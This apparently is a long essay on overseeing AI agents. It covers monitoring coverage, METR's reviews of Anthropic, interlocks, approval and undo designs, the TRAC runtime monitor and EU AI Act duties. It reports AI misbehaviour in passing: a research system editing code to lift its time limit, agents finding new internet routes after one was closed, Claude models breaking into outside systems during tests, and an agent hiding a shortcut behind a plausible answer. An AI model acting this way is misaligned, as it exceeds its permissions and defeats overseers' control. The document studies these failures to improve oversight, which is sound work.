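Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39 percent. For 34 of the 43 defects they did not fix, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were hardly more confident about the code they had fixed, so a manager would have learned very little by asking them whether the agent's work was right. The air traffic controllers in the FAA study were no better at noticing that they had lost track of the traffic.

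Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their thoroughness almost one point higher on a five-point scale for the one they fixed. But they gave these ratings after finishing each task, so finding a defect may have led them to believe they had checked more thoroughly.

### Where the checking failed

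Most participants checked the agent's work, but many of their checks could not have revealed the defect. In one task, the code was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's running total, but it ignored them. Rerunning the example supplied with the task or running a sensible test of cancelled charges would not necessarily have shown this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should then have been zero but would still have included the charge.

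| How far participants got | Silent defects, out of 71 |
| --- | --- |
| Did something beyond running the compulsory checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(Participants fixed two more defects without a test aimed at them.)

Only nine of the 43 failures happened after the participant had evidence of the defect. In five of these she misread the evidence, and in four she recognised the defect but failed to repair it. A better tool for changing the code could have helped in those four cases at most. In the other 34, she never produced evidence that the code needed changing.

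The participants had complete authority over the agent's work, but they still left most of the silent defects in place. The experiment had no group that could only read the code, so it can't show how much that authority helped. It may have helped even with detection, because someone who can run the program on their own examples can learn things that a reader can't.

Programming skill seems to have made a large difference. Beginners fixed 17 percent of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This casts doubt on the hope that people will learn to supervise agents simply by using them, and it fits Bainbridge's argument that supervisors need skills they no longer practise. One of 12 other people the researchers interviewed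 before the experiment said their coding skills were "getting rusty" because AI now wrote everything.

An employer would also have trouble identifying careful supervisors by their activity. Participants typed at about the same rate whether or not they fixed the defect. When they fixed it, they spent 62 percent of the time not typing, compared with 43 percent when they didn't, probably because they were reading and thinking. They also took nearly twice as long, 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8, but some of the extra time must have been spent on the repair.

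### After a failure, and after feedback

Several interviewees said that a visible failure made them pay attention again. One recalled an AI system citing an article that didn't exist. The experiment gives this some support. Participants fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between.

Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a failure sharpens people's attention briefly and that a single success dulls it again. The numbers don't fit that explanation perfectly. Participants fixed 39 percent of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round, so the failure raised the rate only modestly, to 50 percent. If the effect had simply worn off, the rate should have gone back to about 39 percent, but it fell to 9. One correct result may have made people more careless than they were at the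 start. But those 11 tasks came from just six people, and the defects varied greatly in difficulty (participants fixed 75 percent of the easiest kind and 8 percent of the hardest). The researchers adjusted for difficulty and still found a difference, but they call the result suggestive. (They also report that participants fixed 40 percent of all the silent defects that followed a visible failure. Thirteen out of 35 is 37 percent.)

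Feedback looks more promising. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their code had actually performed. The share of silent defects that participants fixed then rose from 28 percent to 51 percent. They aimed their checks better but didn't check more often, and one said the results had suggested "there might be a trap in the questions". Practice could explain some of the gain, but participants had the same power over the code in both rounds, so the improvement must have come from something they learned. Record-only monitoring can help in the same way, by showing people the mistakes in work they have already handed over.

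One task in three contained a silent defect, far more than a good agent would produce, and people tend to miss more defects when they are rare. On the other hand, one participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and didn't deserve much effort, and a programmer whose own product would break may check more carefully. The 39 percent is therefore a poor guide to how often professionals catch an agent's mistakes, but the finding that people can put effort into checking and still miss what matters should hold more widely.

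Some of the neglect was also deliberate. Interviewees described skimming summaries, approving commands without examining them and watching YouTube while an agent worked. One acknowledged that this was bad practice and called it "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness. Others said they checked less when little was at stake, which may be rational, as Moray argued about operators who rarely check a reliable machine.

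### Fruit flies and the four conditions of oversight

The programmers could at least compare the agent's code with a written list of requirements. Scientists often have to judge whether an agent reached its result by an acceptable method, which a list may not spell out. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, describes a computational biology laboratory where researchers test agents such as Claude Code and Codex on ordinary lab tasks. The team lets each run finish without watching it, then examines the output and the logs.

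In one task, the agent had to use video of fruit flies near a small light to calculate how fast each fly moved with the light on and off, then average across the flies. Its answer fell within the permitted margin, so a reviewer who looked only at the answer would have passed it. When the team read the record of the run, they found the agent had used a single fly to stand in for the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to average speed. With different flies, the same shortcut could have produced an equally neat but wrong answer.

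Passi and Singh argue that effective oversight has four conditions:

- Knowledge is an adequate understanding of what the agent can do and how it tends to fail.
- Observation is a sufficient view of what the agent is doing, including its intermediate steps.
- Control is the ability to direct the agent, for example by limiting its tools or requiring it to ask before certain actions.
- Intervention is the ability to step in and correct a failure in time, by pausing the agent, redirecting it or undoing its work.

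These overlap with the causal power and epistemic access that philosophers require of an overseer, but they separate limits a person sets in advance from steps she takes during a run. Yue's order to wait for approval was an attempt at control and her stop messages were attempts at intervention, and the two failed for different reasons.

According to Passi and Singh, intervention depends on the other three conditions, yet developers have given it the most attention. A confirmation prompt is easier to build than a clear account of what the agent has done. The programming experiment supports their view, since most participants who failed to fix a defect did not know there was anything to fix.

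Observation can fail even when an agent's developers log everything. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents had to find the two cities farthest apart among the US cities where presidents were born. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words. Someone who reads 240 words a minute would need half an hour to read them, and a delay that long can remove nearly all the value of stopping the agents.

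A good display can make some errors in an agent's work quicker to find. Ryo, the laboratory's lead researcher on the project, checked one analysis by plotting the positions of a fly's left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates its legs, so if the two lines don't rise and fall in opposition, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. He could see this at a glance, without reading any code. But the same plot would look fine if the agent had shifted every label by one frame when moving data between two programming languages that number video frames differently.

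Control without monitoring also has limits. In 2024, the company Sakana AI tested a system for automating research and limited how long its experiments could run. When experiments exceeded the limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit. A supervisor who had set the limit and then stopped watching would not have known that the system could change it.

Passi and Singh also warn against relying on agents' explanations of their own work, because those explanations can be wrong in ways that are hard to detect. They include chain-of-thought reasoning in this warning, describing it as an after-the-fact explanation. The warning applies less well to text that a model writes before it acts, such as the reasoning that showed investigators what OpenAI's agents were trying to do. Both kinds of text may be incomplete, but an account that an agent gives later, when questioned, probably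 deserves less trust.

All of the laboratory examples come from one team, and Passi and Singh chose them to illustrate an argument. The examples show how a plausible result can hide a bad method. Researchers would need to count cases across many runs to learn how often that happens and how often people watching live would have caught it.

### What developers' monitors read

Nobody could read every run at a large AI company, so developers use automated monitors. Some review what agents have already done, while others check an action before it takes effect. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) treats the two separately. Its asynchronous monitoring category includes software that reads records of agents' work afterwards. Its blocking interventions include isolated environments for training and testing, reviews of proposed code changes, and classifiers that can block actions when staff use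 agents inside the company.

The monitoring software covered roughly half of the text that Anthropic's internal agents processed. A second stage removed likely false alarms and passed about 50 runs a week to researchers, who read them by hand. METR estimated that OpenAI's system could monitor between 75 and 94 percent of the traffic from internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). The companies' figures measure different things, so they don't show which company monitors more closely.

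However accurate a monitor is, it can't catch failures in activity it doesn't read. Suppose it recognises 80 percent of the failures it reads, and failures are equally common in the activity it reads and the activity it doesn't. If it reads half of all activity, it will catch 40 percent of failures. If it reads 75 to 94 percent, it will catch 60 to 75 percent.

The distribution of the gaps in a monitor's coverage also matters, and the share of text covered doesn't capture it. A monitor that reads half of every run will probably see some sign of a failure that lasts for hours. If it instead reads all of some runs and none of others, a failure in an unread run may leave no trace in anything it reads.

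A small team can carefully read fifty runs a week, or about ten per working day. The filter avoids the 10,000 alarms that an unfiltered check could produce when harmful actions are rare, but researchers will never see a harmful run that it discards. If the number of suspicious runs rose tenfold, Anthropic would need more readers or a stricter filter.

A review after the fact is most useful when somebody can still undo the damage, and Anthropic's report makes separate arguments about reversible and irreversible threats. A check before execution doesn't depend on the damage being reversible, because the action can't proceed until the check is done. In the earlier example, where failures cost $100 a run on average, a blocking check that caught only 40 percent of them would save $36 a run if it worked 90 percent of the time, ten times what the watcher who takes half an hour saves.

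The comparison leaves out the delay from interrupting harmless work. If a blocking check wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless actions, it will stop an agent about five times in a run of 500 such actions. A later review with the same error rate wastes the reviewer's time but doesn't delay the agent. A company therefore has a reason to use both kinds of check, and to make the blocking checks less sensitive than the later reviews.

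### A break-in that went unread for months

Three incidents that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 showed the limits of monitoring coverage. Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The test instructions said the models were in a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the real internet.

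Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how staff found the three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts from other runs that also had internet access. In August, while gathering material to share with METR, employees came across these transcripts and found a fourth incident in them, from about seven months earlier, in January.

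The first search missed the January incident because it never reached the transcript. Once somebody scanned the transcript, the incident came to light, and nothing suggests that the transcript was hard to understand. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which a Claude model reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. A person who spent one minute on each of those 9.2 million transcripts would need about 77 working years, so only software can practically review transcripts at this scale. However, the reviewing model may share blind spots with the Claude models it judges.

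By August it was too late to stop the incidents, but Anthropic could still notify the affected organisations and look for causes. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the three incidents Anthropic had found by then, and a separate one during testing by the UK's AI Security Institute, partly to poor operational security and partly to two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

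The same outside partner had built the tests in all four incidents. If any of the other three happened after January, someone who read the January transcript promptly could have had the tests corrected in time to prevent it.

### Reviewers who can see but cannot stop

Preparing records for METR led Anthropic to discover the fourth incident, even though METR had no power over those tests. A reviewer may therefore be useful partly because the organisation under review has to put its records in order. The reviewer does not need the authority to stop an agent for this to help, but there must be a real chance that someone will examine the records.

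METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risk of the companies' internal agents operating outside their developers' control. In those months, a METR staff member also spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic later repaired.

METR's written reviews could also lead to changes, at least in documents. In May, METR (2026) judged that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR then updated its review to anticipate Anthropic's revisions, which it expected to appear in the public report.

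In its August report, Anthropic argued that its models, as of July 2026, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment (pursuing aims their developers didn't intend). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They read only the internal version of the report, so they could see examples Anthropic withheld from the public but couldn't check the underlying records. Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing.

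The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, but they thought this was mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk. The withheld examples also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

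That last finding shows how valuable access can be, because anyone relying on the public report would have thought too highly of the monitoring and could not have discovered this alone. It also means that monitoring contributed little to the low risk in July. As models become more capable, there will be less reason for reassurance unless the monitoring improves.

METR soon got a much closer view. The Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that on 15 October, five days before the review came out, Anthropic announced that six METR staff were getting nearly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk assessors. Anthropic also gave up any veto over publication of the METR staff's risk analysis. It kept the right to redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether it had done so.

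In November, this arrangement produced two documents that the public could check only in part. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on the private report and extensive internal data. METR agreed that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was published without most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic redacted that evidence, saying that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers have to trust METR that the evidence supports them.

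*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges objects that METR has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and isn't independent enough. METR itself has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

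Gyges is right that METR lacks the authority of a bank supervisor, who is backed by a regulator. METR can only report what it finds. The arrangement is also weaker than ordinary advisory monitoring in one respect, because Anthropic, the company under review, decides what to do about METR's advice and how much of the evidence anyone else may see. A patient has no such say in whether a hospital listens to a remote doctor.

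Monitoring without the power to stop a system can still be a check on it, if providing information counts as one. METR's work led to repairs in Anthropic's monitoring, and gathering material for it uncovered a break-in that the company's own search had missed. METR's October review corrected a public impression that was too favourable. Regulators, customers and Anthropic's own staff can act on such findings even though METR can't, if they believe them and learn enough detail to know what to ask for.

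The people who can stop a system also have to learn of a danger in time. The August report described Anthropic's models as they stood on 15 July. METR published its view of the misalignment risk 14 weeks after that date. Two weeks later, it published its view that the models might have crossed an early warning threshold. If the models had been dangerous in July, neither review could have prevented harm in the weeks before it appeared.

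## Oversight designs for AI agents when people are too slow

METR's reviews of Anthropic took weeks, but an AI agent can do lasting damage in seconds. If a company's staff can't respond that quickly, the company can slow the harm down or have software block harmful actions without waiting for a person. The right choice depends on what the agent is doing, so one agent may need different safeguards for different tasks.

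### A lender's customer-service agent

Suppose a consumer lender uses an agent to answer customers' questions about their existing loans and to tidy its database. On an average day, the agent handles 1,000 cases, reading 5,000 records, sending 800 emails and deleting 200 outdated entries. It runs around the clock, but a supervisor follows its log only from 9 AM to 5 PM on weekdays, alongside her other work. She takes about 20 minutes to respond to trouble: 12 to notice it, 5 to understand it and 3 to get the agent stopped. Nobody is watching from Friday evening to Monday morning, so over a weekend the response can take 64 hours. These figures are invented, and a real company would have to measure its own.

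| Action | First visible sign | Time to harm | Supervisor's response time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading the wrong customer's record | The request appears in the log | 30 seconds, if the agent copies the details into an email | 20 minutes |
| Sending a wrong email | The draft appears in the log | 5 seconds | 20 minutes |
| Deleting an entry that the lender needs | The command appears in the log | Less than a second | 20 minutes |

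She is too late for all three. If the agent deletes 50 entries a second and is wrong about which ones are outdated, it will remove 60,000 before she stops it. Even if a better dashboard halved her response time, the agent would still remove 30,000.

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends deciding how closely to monitor an agent based on the stakes and reversibility of its actions and on what its tools and memory allow it to do. It classifies sending messages and deleting data as irreversible. That is a sensible default, but the lender can make deletions reversible by keeping copies of the data.

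### Interlocks and narrow permissions

An interlock is a device or rule that blocks a dangerous action without waiting for a person. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes one for agents that act through software tools. When the agent requests an action, the interlock suspends the request, works out the state the action would leave the system in, and checks that state against a policy. The action takes effect only if the policy allows it. The agent's speed is no longer a problem, because the action has to wait for the check.

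Narrow permissions are simpler still. The lender could replace the agent's general search of the database with a tool that accepts a case number and returns only that customer's record. The email tool could send only to the address on file. These limits hold even if the agent misunderstands or loses its instructions.

Narrow permissions also prevent some legitimate work. If a couple has a joint loan and the lender keeps a separate record for each of them, the agent will see only one of the records. Staff will ask for exceptions, and each exception widens the permission.

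Restricting a tool doesn't protect data that the agent can reach another way, such as through permission to write its own database queries. OpenAI's agents, for example, found a new way onto the internet after responders had closed the first. A rule also covers only the failures somebody anticipated. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) make this point in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, in response to people who would rather constrain agents than monitor them.

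Some rules can't be enforced by any interlock. According to *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a monitor that only watches a program and halts it can enforce only what computer scientists call safety properties, which are rules that some bad thing must never happen. Such a monitor can enforce "Never email anyone who isn't a customer" but not "Answer every complaint", because blocking actions can't produce an answer. The paper also cites earlier work that distinguishes actions a monitor can control from those it can only observe. For example, the lender can block an email before it leaves but can't stop the customer from forwarding it.

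Logs have to show which actions the interlock blocked. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) presents monitoring software that distinguishes a rejected attempt from a completed action. Otherwise, the lender's staff might see 500 deletions in the log, not realize they were blocked, and start restoring entries that are still there. The software also lets an agent recover after a rejection, so one blocked action doesn't have to end the run.

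### Approval before irreversible acts

An agent that needs a person's approval before it acts can't do harm while it waits, however slow the person is. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) notes that developers can build these approval checkpoints into the harness to control how much the agent can do on its own.

Approving 800 emails a day at two minutes each would take nearly 27 hours of staff time, which is more than three full-time jobs. If staff approved only emails that promise money, threaten legal action or go to several customers, there might be 40 a day, which would take 80 minutes.

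People may also stop reading what they approve. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, call this "approval fatigue" and blame the stream of prompts that agents send their users. One of their suggestions is batch review, in which the agent finishes a logical unit of work and then shows all its changes together. A supervisor can judge a list of 20 proposed deletions more easily than 20 separate prompts because an entry that doesn't belong stands out, but she can also approve 20 mistakes with one click.

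The lender must also decide what happens when nobody answers a request. If the agent goes ahead after ten minutes without a reply, the supervisor can veto its actions only during office hours. A request that isn't answered in time should therefore count as refused.

### Delays, rate limits and undo

The lender can also give its supervisor more time. If the agent's delete command only hides an entry, and a separate program erases it 30 days later, the time to harm rises from under a second to a month. Even a supervisor who takes 64 hours to respond over a weekend would then be early enough.

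A rate limit reduces how much people have to restore. If they take 20 minutes to respond, a limit of 100 deletions an hour leaves them 33 entries to recover instead of 60,000. This barely disrupts a normal day's work, since the agent can make its usual 200 deletions in two hours. The limit has to count entries rather than commands, because one command can delete a whole table.

For emails, a 30-minute hold in the outbox would leave the supervisor ten minutes to spare. The hold helps only if someone or something identifies the bad emails in that time. Outside office hours, the lender could hold everything until 9:30 the next working morning, but a customer who writes at 6 PM to ask how to avoid a fee due at midnight would then get her answer too late.

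Undo also has drawbacks. The hidden entries still contain personal data, which a customer may have asked the lender to erase. And if another program cancels the customer's payment plan because an entry is missing, restoring the entry won't reinstate the plan.

*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype, TaskVM, that shows users what they can undo by marking each action as reversible, compensatable or irreversible. A wrong email is at best compensatable, since the lender can send a correction but can't take the email back.

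Users of TaskVM state what should change and what must stay the same. In one example, someone postpones a briefing by a day, which should change the calendar entry and the team announcement but leave a flight booking alone. A separate verifier, which shares none of the agent's reasoning, checks fresh screenshots to confirm that both conditions are met before the software marks the task complete. If the user wants to go back, a preview shows which steps the software can reverse automatically and which it can't.

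On a benchmark of 36 tasks, TaskVM met such requirements more often than agents that work from a plan, but used more computing. Yang and colleagues then had 37 people compare it with a chat interface. Both interfaces replayed runs with the same outcomes, so any difference came from the display. People felt better able to recover from mistakes with TaskVM and trusted it more.

The study doesn't show that users would recover from more mistakes. Their extra trust also carries a risk, because the agent had performed no better and people who trust an agent more may check it less. Fourteen participants came back to try TaskVM with a live model on their own tasks and used its recovery functions, but that session was exploratory. The verifier can also check only what appears on the screen, so it would miss damage to any part of the lender's database that wasn't displayed.

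### Monitors that intervene during a run

Nobody will read all 800 of the lender's emails during the half-hour hold, so software has to pick out the suspicious ones. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) describes monitors that detect when an agent breaks a rule during a run and can also change what it does next.

The TRAC method has two parts. A labeler, which can be a language model, marks each step with simple facts such as "backup confirmed" or "entry deleted". A conventional program then checks the order of those facts against a rule in linear temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must happen before, after or until another event.

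One example is the rule that the agent must not delete an entry until a backup exists. After each step, the program rewrites the rule as whatever still has to hold. If the step was a backup, the rule is satisfied and nothing is left to check. If the step was a deletion with no backup, no later step can satisfy the rule, so the program reports a violation. After any other step, the rule stays the same. Alamdari and colleagues prove that these verdicts are always correct if the labels are perfect, but the labels won't be perfect in practice.

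The simpler alternative is to give a language model the whole log and ask whether the agent broke a rule, but models are worse at this. The researchers generated logs of random events and asked models whether one event was eventually followed by another, with between 1 and 1,000 steps separating the two. Smaller models began to fail at a gap of about ten steps and fell nearly to chance. The strongest models handled this simple rule but showed a similar decline with a more complex one. In logs from simulated tasks, small models that only supplied labels for TRAC did better than large models judging alone. (The large models included Gemini 2.5 Pro, and newer ones may do better.)

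To act before a violation, TRAC samples several ways the agent might continue over the next three steps and estimates how likely it is to break a rule. If the risk is too high, TRAC intervenes in one of three ways:

- It draws five possible outputs from the agent and uses the one with the fewest predicted violations.
- It adds a reminder of the rule to the agent's prompt.
- It takes the next action from a copy of the model that has instructions only to obey the rules, and none to complete the task.

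Alamdari and colleagues tested these interventions in simulations of truck deliveries, cooking and science experiments, with 40 runs for each method. The agents saw the rules at every step but still broke some of them. For every combination of model and simulation, at least one intervention reduced violations, and the agents' performance on the task did not get significantly worse.

That is encouraging, but the lender would have to find out which intervention suits its agent. The researchers also avoided models so capable that they rarely broke the rules, so a stronger agent may benefit less. Prediction may also be harder outside a simulation. TRAC's formula assumes that no new information arrives during the agent's next few outputs, whereas the lender's agent decides what to write after it sees what the database returns.

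None of the three interventions stops the run or calls a person. The lender could also pause the run when the risk stays high after a reminder, so that its supervisor reads only those cases.

Monitors also use computing power. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic's classifiers for detecting policy violations once added 23 percent to its computing costs. Anthropic cut this to about 1 percent by running a light check on everything and a thorough one only on what the light check flags. Any violation the light check misses never gets the thorough check.

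### A stop that does not go through the agent

Yue's messages failed because they had to pass through the software she was trying to stop. The lender's stop should instead act on the systems the agent depends on, by cancelling the agent's passwords for the database and the mail server. It should also freeze the outbox and end any background jobs, which could otherwise continue after the agent stops.

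Only a drill can show how quickly the stop works. The lender could plant a harmless sign of trouble when the supervisor isn't expecting it and measure the time until the agent's last action. Suppose nine of ten drills take 15 minutes and one takes 70, because the supervisor is at lunch and her deputy's password has expired. The average is about 20 minutes, as the lender assumed, but in the slow drill every held email would have gone out and the agent would have hidden about 117 entries. The lender should plan for the slow drill rather than the average, either by lengthening the hold or by making sure a deputy can always act.

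Drills on the live system interrupt customers' cases, but drills on a copy can't reveal that the live control is broken. A monthly live drill at a quiet hour is a reasonable compromise if some drills also fall on busy days.

Even a perfect stop mechanism works only on the company's own agents. Reid and colleagues point out that an organisation can no longer act alone once its agents deal with agents that others govern. If the lender's agent has already sent a wrong balance to a debt collector's agent, stopping the lender's agent won't keep the collector's agent from using that balance.

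### Records that lead to repairs

Once the lender has narrowed the agent's access and put a hold on its emails, a mistaken read does little immediate harm. Record-only monitoring is enough for the reads that remain, as long as everyone knows that it only records. On a list of safeguards, "recorded, with no live stop" is a better label than "monitored", which a manager may take to mean that somebody could step in.

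Someone also needs to have a duty to act on the record. The lender could give a named engineer five working days to repair each confirmed fault. If the repair takes longer, the agent loses the tool involved until the repair is done. Without this duty, the lender may stop at a single fix, as Knight Capital did after its first erroneous orders.

Storing everything is expensive, and Srikumar and Nguyen advise companies to log selected details and to monitor high-stakes uses more heavily. They point out that network security teams once made a similar change by recording a sample of traffic, such as one packet in 1,000. But sampling finds rare faults slowly. If the lender handles 1,000 cases a day, one in 1,000 goes wrong, and reviewers read 1 percent at random, they will find a faulty case about every 100 days. They would do better to have software search the whole log for warning signs and choose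 which cases they read.

The lender might settle on these arrangements:

| Action | Arrangement | What people still have to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading a record | Access to the open case only, with record-only monitoring | Repair confirmed faults within five working days |
| Sending a routine email | An automated monitor and a 30-minute hold, or until 9:30 AM if written out of hours | Check flagged emails before the hold ends |
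| Sending an email that promises money, threatens legal action or goes to several customers | Approval, with unanswered requests expiring | Read and decide |
| Hiding a database entry | A limit of 100 an hour, restorable for 30 days | Notice mistakes within 30 days |
| Erasing an entry permanently | The agent has no permission | Nothing |

### The watcher's job

These arrangements give the supervisor less to do in a hurry, but she still has to do it well. Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument about fading skills to AI agents and list ways for developers and employers to respond. They report no experiments of their own. They present two of their proposals as new and base the rest on earlier research, much of it about other kinds of automation.

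| Proposal | What tests have found |
| --- | --- |
| Enforced breaks | In Mackworth's clock experiments, people recovered fully after a half-hour break |
| Regular work without the AI system, to keep skills up | Extra decisions slowed the decline in an air-defence simulation, but that did not test skills over months |
| Planting known errors to see whether the overseer catches them | Programmers fixed more silent defects after they saw how their earlier code had performed, though practice may explain part of this |
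| Rotating people between tasks | A drone squadron changed how often its pilots switched shifts and fatigue did not fall, but that is a different kind of rotation |
| Tracking whether a reviewer asks for more information when the stakes rise | New proposal with no test |
| Tracking whether the agent's style changes as the reviewer tires | New proposal with no test |

The proposals are meant for people who supervise AI agents for months, but none of these results comes from people who did that. Breaks have the best evidence and are easy to arrange. Prompting people to pay attention looks less promising, based on the drone simulation with chimes.

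The lender could start by cutting false alarms. If its monitor wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless emails, the supervisor gets about eight false alarms a day and spends about 16 minutes on them. At 10 percent, she would get 80 and spend more than two and a half hours.

To keep her skills up, she could answer some customers each day without the agent. For the most important approvals, Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers record their own decision before seeing the agent's, so that its answer doesn't influence theirs. That would be too slow for all 40 emails, but reasonable for the few that promise large sums.

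The lender could test how well its approvals work by planting errors. Airport security already does this with software that adds images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags. If the supervisor catches seven out of ten planted errors, the lender can assume that approval stops about 70 percent of similar real ones. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking whether reviewers spend less time on each approval over time, but they warn that this is workplace surveillance and that people adapt to whatever their employer measures. For example, a supervisor who knows her manager likes long reviews can leave a window open while she does something else.

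The overseer's authority should match her responsibility. If the lender blames her for bad emails, she must have time to read what she approves and be able to stop the agent without asking anyone. Otherwise, she becomes what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Mitchell and colleagues add that an overseer shouldn't benefit from the work she approves or have volume targets, so the lender shouldn't pay her a bonus for every case the agent closes.

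Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a possible feedback loop. If a developer trains an agent on its users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, training may favour confident summaries that hide problems. This is plausible, but they have not measured it.

Mitchell and colleagues distinguish agents, which take actions that people have to authorise, from search engines, which return results for people to evaluate. They make this distinction in reply to people who expect the problem to fade as users get used to agents, as they did with search engines. The programming experiment with silent defects also gives little support to that expectation.

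### False stops, routine approvals and half-finished work

A false stop does harm too, because customers wait and staff have to restart the work. If each one costs the lender $5 and there are 100 false alarms for every real one, the lender spends about $500 on false stops for each real stop. That is worth paying to prevent a mass deletion that would cost $20,000 to put right, but not to prevent an email that a $50 apology would fix. The lender can reduce the cost by pausing only the suspicious action and letting the rest of the run continue. False stops are a much stronger objection for an agent that handles emergency calls, where one could lead to a death.

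Approvals become routine, and no design fully prevents this. A check that catches 70 percent of errors is still worth having if it costs the lender little and the lender knows the catch rate. The check becomes dangerous when a manager assumes it catches every error and therefore removes the hold or the undo period.

Automatic stops can have the same effect on the people behind them. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that overconfidence in monitoring could lead companies to deploy unsafe systems, and a supervisor may grow complacent once her monitor has proved reliable. Her complacency does little harm when the monitor works, as in NASA's experiment with controllers, but when the monitor misses something, she gets no alert. The lender should therefore assume that anything its monitor misses will also get past the supervisor, and rely on the undo period and the rate limit to contain the damage.

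Stopping an agent midway through a task can be worse than letting it finish. Suppose the agent is merging two entries for the same customer, and it hides the old entries before it creates the new one. If the supervisor stops it between those steps, the customer has no entry, and her next payment may go astray. The standard remedy is a database transaction, which either completes a group of steps or undoes them all. Emails can't be part of a transaction, so the agent should send them last.

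When a task involves several companies' systems, a transaction may not be possible. Yang and colleagues draw on an older idea from distributed computing, which pairs each step with another that offsets it. The lender could also provide one control that lets the agent finish its current case and another that stops it at once. The supervisor would normally use the first and reserve the second for failures such as a mass deletion, which does more damage the longer it runs.

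### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's duties of human oversight apply to systems that it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the law's current text, says that people must be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the design must enable overseers to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
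- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Article 14 governs how the system is designed and supplied, while Article 26 covers the organisation that uses it. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires that organisation to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisation must also monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and report serious incidents. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk as the law defines it, it must tell the provider and the authorities, and suspend use.

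These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. A system on the market before the relevant date is generally exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Developers change agents often, so many agents may lose that exemption, depending on which changes count as significant.

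Whether the lender's agent is high-risk depends on its intended purpose. Annex III covers the assessment of people's creditworthiness, but the law firm ADVANT Nctm reports that the Commission's guidelines exclude systems used exclusively for customer service, so the agent as described so far probably falls outside that category. The lender should write down why, because the privacy association IAPP points out that calling a system "just a chatbot" is not a legal analysis.

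The answer changes if the lender also has the agent rank loan applicants. Two law firms' accounts of the Commission's draft guidelines suggest the lender couldn't avoid this by technical means. Arthur Cox says the draft assesses complex and agentic systems as a whole, so splitting the ranking into a separate component might not help. Hogan Lovells says a provider can't avoid the high-risk category just by adding human oversight. It also warns that a general-purpose agent can fall into the category if its documentation doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses.

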